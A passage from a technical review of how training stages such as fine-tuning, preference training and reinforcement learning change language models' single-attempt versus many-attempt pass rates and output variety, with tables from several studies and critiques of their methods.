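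The Apple team also varied the number of tokens per parameter from 10 to 160 in separate runs, and fitted a law with one term for S and one for n. The law's average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. Its coefficients for HumanEval imply that doubling n for a model with 17.6 billion parameters and 357 billion training tokens would raise pass@1 from about 41% to 45%. This is one of the clearest estimates of how pretraining data affects generated answers, but it covers only a single attempt.

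For many attempts, the paper fits

log(−log pass@k) = constant + u·log C + v·log k + w·log C·log k

The last term is an interaction that makes the curve in k steeper for models with more compute. The formula predicted HumanEval pass rates with an average error of 2.8 points on held-out data. A steeper curve needn't mean that the distribution of pass rates differs at its hard end. In the fixed-α table above, the slope of −log pass@k between k = 1 and k = 10 rises from 0.11 at the low end of compute to 0.31 at the high end, even though α is the same throughout.

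The derivation offered for the formula is unsound. It starts from a correct inequality for a problem with success probability p:

pass@k ≥ k·p·e^(−kp)

It then treats this lower bound as an approximation. The bound peaks at 37% when k = 1/p and then falls, while pass@k keeps rising. With p = 0.1, the bound is 37% at k = 10 and 0.05% at k = 100, while the true values are 65% and above 99.99%. The derivation also gets the sign of log k wrong. The only support for the formula is therefore its fit, which used at most 32 attempts, and nothing supports extending it to thousands.

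The pretraining studies from 2026 give mixed evidence. Roberts and colleagues' formulas, which model task loss the same way as pretraining loss, predicted results for models well outside the fitted range, but their measure of success was itself a kind of loss. In Zhao and colleagues' pretraining run, pass@16 stopped improving while held-out loss kept falling. Despite the caveats noted earlier, that run is more relevant because it involved many attempts at real answers.

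Held-out loss seems to be a reasonable guide to pass rates within a series of models that share training data and a recipe, and loss on reference answers seems to be a better guide than loss on general text. Held-out loss is a poor basis for comparing models trained on different data. The evidence is weakest for pass@k at large k, because the only fits beyond a few dozen sampled attempts come from Pythia models on 128 grade-school problems, where the best model's attempts succeeded less than 2% of the time.

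## Fine-tuning that improves single attempts and lowers pass@k

Fine-tuning can increase the number of problems a model solves in a single attempt while reducing the number it solves in repeated attempts. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), a different team from the two Chen teams cited earlier, found this in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems for four epochs, or full passes over the data, and tested it on 500 others. The model learned to give the final answer with no working.

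| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Llama-3-70B behaved similarly. Its pass@1 rose from 5.9% to 7.9%, while its pass@256 fell from 68.8% to 44.2%. For the smaller model, the effective exponent between k = 256 and k = 4,000 dropped from 0.25 to 0.15. More training flattened the failure curve here, whereas in Levi's theory more data steepens it.

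Fine-tuning can't improve single attempts and lower pass@k on the same problem, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises with p at every k. Over the four epochs, p must therefore have risen on some test problems and fallen on others.

On AIME 2024, the 8B model's pass@4,000 fell even further, from 80.5% to 35.8%. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would find the right one within 4,000 attempts 98% of the time. After one epoch the model's pass@1 was only 0.2%, and most of the later drop in pass@4,000 was probably a loss of lucky guesses. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers too, so guessing may explain part of the drop there.

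### Confidence in wrong answers

Chen, Raventós and colleagues explain the fall in pass@k with an example of two models and two problems. The first model solves one problem with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. The second solves each with probability 0.1.

| | First model (1, 0) | Second model (0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 10% |
| Pass@6 | 50% | 47% |
| Pass@7 | 50% | 52% |
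| Pass@50 | 50% | 99.5% |
| Cross-entropy (nats) | infinite | 2.30 |

The second model is ahead from seven attempts onward. It also has lower cross-entropy, which the paper doesn't mention and which complicates its argument. The paper treats minimizing cross-entropy as equivalent to maximizing pass@1 on the training set. The two are equivalent for a single problem, or if the model can fit every problem perfectly, but not for an average over several problems. Pass@1 is the arithmetic mean of the success probabilities, while e raised to minus the cross-entropy is their geometric mean. The geometric mean is 0 for the first model and 0.1 for the second.

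Minimizing cross-entropy can make a model overconfident even though the loss heavily penalizes confident errors. This is probably because the penalty applies only to training problems, and after several epochs the model has memorized many of those answers. It can then be equally confident on test problems, even when its answers are wrong.

The measurements fit this account. The probability that the 8B model assigned to its own greedy answer rose steadily during training, and by the end only a small portion of its highly confident answers were correct. Drawing more samples from such a model helps little, because most of them repeat the same wrong answer.

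How confident a model should be depends on how many attempts it gets. Suppose its first-choice answer is right on 70% of problems and its second choice is right on the other 30%, and it can't distinguish the two kinds of problem. With one attempt, it should put all its probability on the first choice. With two attempts, the best probability for the first choice is 70%. With ten, it is 52%, which gives a pass@10 of 99.9%, compared with 70% if all the probability were on the first choice.

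Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove general bounds of this kind. Let a be the accuracy of the first choice, and suppose the top m choices include the right answer on at least a share 1 − ε of problems. For the best pass@k, the probability of the first choice is then at most

1 − (m − 1) / [(m − 1)·((m − 1)·a/(1 − a − ε))^(1/(k−1)) + 1]

With a = 0.2, m = 10 and ε = 0.1, for example, the limit is 63% at k = 2 and 10% at k = 256, and it approaches 1/m as k grows. A lower bound that depends on the accuracies of the top two choices also falls as k grows, and it approaches 1 as k approaches 1.

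Both bounds assume that higher-ranked answers are at least as likely to be right as lower-ranked ones, which was roughly true of the fine-tuned model. They also assume the same set of probabilities for every problem. If a model is confident only on the problems it can solve, that confidence does not lower its pass@k.

### Held-out loss in the same runs

If held-out loss rose as pass@256 fell, an evaluator tracking it would have seen a warning. Chen, Raventós and colleagues don't report cross-entropy on the test problems, but their pass rates allow an estimate. For any p above zero,

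−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

Averaging over problems turns each power into a failure rate:

average of −ln p = sum over k of (failure rate at k)/k

When only one answer string is correct, the left side is the held-out loss per answer. The loss is therefore a weighted sum of failure rates, with about equal weight on each tenfold range of k. A model that succeeds more often at k = 1 but less often from k = 16 to k = 4,000 will usually have a higher loss.

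Interpolating between the four published values of k gives an estimate of this sum up to k = 4,000. For the 8B model, it is about 5.0 nats after each of the first two epochs, 5.4 after the third and 6.0 after the fourth. For the 70B model, it rises from 4.8 to 6.0. Failures at larger k would add to the sum, probably most after the last epoch, when the most problems remained unsolved. The estimate assumes sampling at temperature 1 and ignores answers with several accepted forms.

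Held-out loss therefore almost certainly rose in these runs, and the conflict was mostly between pass@k and training loss. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss would have avoided nearly all of the damage to the 8B model. But held-out loss doesn't always rise when coverage gets worse. In the graph-reasoning runs described earlier, fresh examples lowered the loss while the coverage profile deteriorated.

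Single-output scores often give no warning either. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes an ordinary 1-billion-parameter language model trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its held-out loss rose, but the gap in loss between right and wrong multiple-choice options kept widening, and accuracy depends only on how those losses compare. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, judged scores on the trained task stayed level after held-out loss began to rise, but instruction-following got worse in about half the cases. One of the steepest drops was from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight.

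### Easy examples and a loss for many attempts

To find out which training examples lower pass@k, Chen, Raventós and colleagues calculated how one small update on a batch of unseen examples would change average −log pass@256 on the test problems, separately for each of the five difficulty levels in MATH. Early in the first epoch, examples at every level improved pass@256. By 86% of the way through the epoch, level 2 examples no longer helped and level 1 examples made it worse. The model hadn't trained on these examples before, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

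Their remedy, Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO), replaces the loss −ln p on each training answer with

−ln(1 − (1 − p)^k)

This is the negative log of the chance that k attempts produce the answer at least once. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = k·p·(1 − p)^(k−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

At k = 1, F is always 1 and DCO is ordinary training. At k = 256, an answer with probability 0.1% keeps 88% of its gradient, one with 1% keeps 21%, and one with 5% keeps almost none. The team also replaced any example whose F was below 0.3, which at k = 256 happens once the model gives the answer a probability of about 0.8%. TailSFT also skips examples the model has already learned, but it identifies them by how far their loss has fallen.

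On MATH, DCO kept the model's confidence much lower. Results were best when the k used in training was close to the number of attempts used in testing, and no single k was best for every number of attempts. Models trained for large k did worse at pass@1, so a developer has to know the number of attempts in advance.

The problem was much milder when the model learned from worked solutions. There, p is the total probability of reaching the right answer by any route, which the team estimated by sampling 64 solutions per training problem. They compared ordinary training with DCO at k = 64:

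| Epoch | Loss | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | DCO | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | DCO | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | DCO | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

Ordinary training raised pass@64 by about 10 points and then left it roughly flat. The collapse in the first table therefore depends heavily on asking the model to answer without showing its working. DCO raised pass@64 by 3.4 points by the fifth epoch and lowered pass@1 by 2.1 points. The extra sampling takes roughly ten times as much computation as the training step.

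In theorem proving, guessing can't inflate the results, because the proof assistant Lean checks every step. The team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Lean proofs and limited its confidence in each proof step instead of in the whole proof. If the model spreads its probability over about eight options per step, a four-step proof has a probability of about 1 in 4,096, so 4,000 attempts are barely enough to find it. The best number of options per step is smaller for longer proofs.

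With 4,000 attempts per theorem, the ordinary model proved 55.6% of 2,000 test theorems, and the four step-wise versions proved between 55.8% and 56.5%. Those gains are within the margin of error. Together, the five models proved 62.2%, while the ordinary model proved 57.0% when given five times as many attempts. Some of this substantial gap may come from combining separately trained models. Pooling attempts from five separately trained ordinary models would have tested this.

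### The stage at which outputs narrow

Fine-tuning is one stage of post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a finished product. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They drew 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning, using a network that turns each text into a vector. The table shows how much this variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety. Preference training teaches a model from pairs of better and worse responses.

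| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models learned from reasoning written by two teacher models, and the Instruct models from a broader mix of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine where the narrowing happens. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some of the variety that model had lost. The result in the last row is also less impressive than it looks, because training hadn't changed those models much. They got 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems right with greedy decoding, compared with 56% for the base model.

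A model can lose variety without losing useful attempts. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on HumanEval, so most of the variety lost there was among wrong programs. The share that remained was 38% on MBPP, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on instruction-following.

Pass rates did not generally collapse at k = 16. On GSM8K, every model solved 94% to 97% of the problems within 16 attempts. On HumanEval, the final Think model scored higher than the Instruct model with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%). The Instruct model scored higher with 16 attempts (98.2% against 95.7%), but that gap is only about four problems.

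### Fine-tuning that restores variety

Whether fine-tuning narrows a model depends partly on how many acceptable answers the training data includes for each prompt. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi tested this in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), using variants of tic-tac-toe, where a solver can list every optimal move. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on either one optimal move per position or all of them, with the same number of training rows. Training on one move per position made the model nearly deterministic in some settings, and it lost more variety than its accuracy required. Training on all the optimal moves preserved more variety, but without written reasoning that model was often less accurate.

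Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that fine-tuning on enough varied data can correct a model whose answers vary too little or too much. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little. On three large opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller datasets could make the mismatch worse, and one model's ratio rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

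For programs, they used structural similarity instead of exact matches. Before fine-tuning, the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 is the human level. Fine-tuning on accepted human submissions moved all four toward 1.

They also prove that the gap between the two matching rates is at most the square root of the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.01 nats limits the gap to 0.1, but at 1 nat or more the bound is uninformative, because two rates can't differ by more than 1. The divergence for long answers easily exceeds 1 nat. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety, not pass@k, so their results don't show that a model with human-like variety solves more problems.

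*Don't Repeat Yourself* provides that evidence for code. In its method, the model writes five solutions to each problem in sequence, each time seeing its earlier solutions and a request for a different one. The method then fine-tunes the model on each solution as if the model had written it without seeing the others. No one checks whether the solutions are correct. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with a control trained on five independently sampled solutions.

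| Benchmark | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@100, before → after | Change in pass@100, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% → 73.5% | 85.1% → 96.0% | +0.7 points |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% → 64.8% | 74.9% → 87.4% | +1.8 points |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% → 29.3% | 50.7% → 63.2% | −3.4 points |

The new model outperformed the original from two or three attempts onward. It solved 244 of 600 problems that the original never solved in 200 attempts. The gains also appeared on problems left out of its training.

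Some of the original model's failures came from the decoder. At every step, sampling discarded the least probable tokens, those outside the top 95% of probability, which can make a correct program impossible to generate. Raising the temperature to 2.6 brought the original model to 91.0% on HumanEval+ with no training, so better decoding recovers perhaps half of that gain.

### Training losses meant to preserve variety

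Other methods keep the usual training examples but change the loss. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) multiply the loss on each token by the probability that the original, frozen model gives that token. A variant, PriFT-mass, trains only on tokens that rank high enough in the frozen model's predictions. They compare both with DFT, an earlier method that weights the loss by the current model's probabilities. They trained each model for one pass over 100,000 worked solutions and averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

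| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single sample | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@16 | Qwen3-8B-Base, single sample | Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% | 29.9% | 66.4% |
| Standard | 23.5% | 55.5% | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% | 36.4% | 57.4% |
| PriFT | 39.7% | 68.6% | 36.7% | 63.8% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% | 39.2% | 65.6% |

Standard fine-tuning lowered pass@16 by about 9 and 11 points after only one epoch, so the drop doesn't require repeated data. Both models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, and their pass@16 was high before fine-tuning.

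The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so when DFT multiplies it by p, the gradient of p remains. DFT therefore raises the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities, while cross-entropy raises the geometric mean, the same two means as in the two-model example. As expected, DFT did far better than standard training on single samples and about the same at k = 16. DFT also gives larger updates to tokens that the model already favors, which makes the model favor them more and enlarges their later updates. PriFT prevents this feedback by freezing the weights. It had the best balance of the two scores, although on Qwen3-8B-Base neither version quite matched the untrained model's pass@16.

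*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) adds a penalty that pulls the probability of a target token toward one half, but only at positions where several continuations are plausible under the model. Before reinforcement learning, the penalty slightly lowered average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was higher than with standard training by 1.2 points on a Qwen model and 2.1 on a Llama model. The Llama gain depends on the share of tokens that the penalty skips. Skipping 70% gave 37.7% accuracy, but skipping 50% or 80% gave 35.7%, the same as standard training. The paper measures how much the outputs overlap in wording, but it does not measure pass@k.

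### Reinforcement learning at small and large k

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is the average probability that a single attempt succeeds, which is pass@1. Reinforcement learning therefore directly optimizes pass@1.

*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yue and colleagues in which models trained this way beat their base models at small k but fell behind once k reached the tens or hundreds. Sampling the trained models at a higher temperature narrowed the gap but did not close it. These results support the view that much of the gain in pass@1 comes from concentrating probability on answers the base model could already produce.

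Pass@k doesn't always fall during reinforcement learning. Bangera and Gupta found that pass@256 rose slightly. Reinforcement learning can also repair pass@k after an earlier stage damages it, at least at k = 16. Wang and colleagues found that it raised the pass@16 of the standard fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base in the table above from 55.0% to 70.2%, which more than made up for the loss in fine-tuning and equaled the best result from a PriFT model.

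### What pass@k leaves out

A stable pass@k doesn't prove that a model's outputs are still varied. Rath and colleagues point out that on any one problem, pass@k depends only on the probability that a single attempt is correct. A model that writes one correct program with probability 0.2 has the same pass@k as one that writes 20 different correct programs with probability 0.01 each. Pass@k reflects how success is spread across problems, but not across different solutions to the same problem.

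In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K either with reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on its own shortest correct solutions. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers per problem, while fine-tuning increased it. Much of that difference reflects accuracy, because a model that is wrong more often has more chances to produce different wrong answers. But even among correct solutions, the share of distinct three-word sequences was about 15% lower after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Pass@1 was 63.4% after reinforcement learning and 57.1% after fine-tuning, while pass@32 was about 97% for both.

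The argument holds regardless of the experiment, which had only 100 test problems and could have missed differences of 2 to 3 points in pass@32.

Rath and colleagues also show why a comparison of training methods should include the original model. On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning at k = 1 and k = 2. But neither method did significantly better than the original model at any k, and fine-tuning did significantly worse than it up to k = 4.

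### When a fall at large k matters

A developer who can check answers automatically should compare models at the number of attempts users will make. The Llama model does better after four epochs than after one when it gets one attempt per problem (7.4% against 4.4%), but worse when it gets 16 attempts and a reliable verifier (22.9% against 30.0%). A fall in pass@k at k = 4,000 doesn't matter to someone who will never sample more than ten times.

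A fall in pass@k at large k matters little to users without a verifier, because they can't pick out the rare correct attempt. It also matters little when the successes at large k are guesses, as they mostly were on AIME. Variety among correct solutions has its own uses, for example when someone wants several designs to choose from, or when a program that passes the tests has a hidden flaw that every copy would share.

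The drop in pass@k matters more if reinforcement learning comes next, since that training needs some successes to start from. In a group of eight attempts, a problem with p = 0.1 yields at least one success 57% of the time, and a problem with p = 0.001 less than 1% of the time. Fine-tuning that moves many problems from p = 0.1 to p = 0.001 removes them from later training, even if it raises pass@1.

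When pass@k counts a harmful output as a success, a lower score at large k is an improvement. Narrowing the output distribution produces that improvement only if the model concentrates its probability on safe replies. On prompts where the most probable reply is harmful, narrowing makes harmful replies more frequent.
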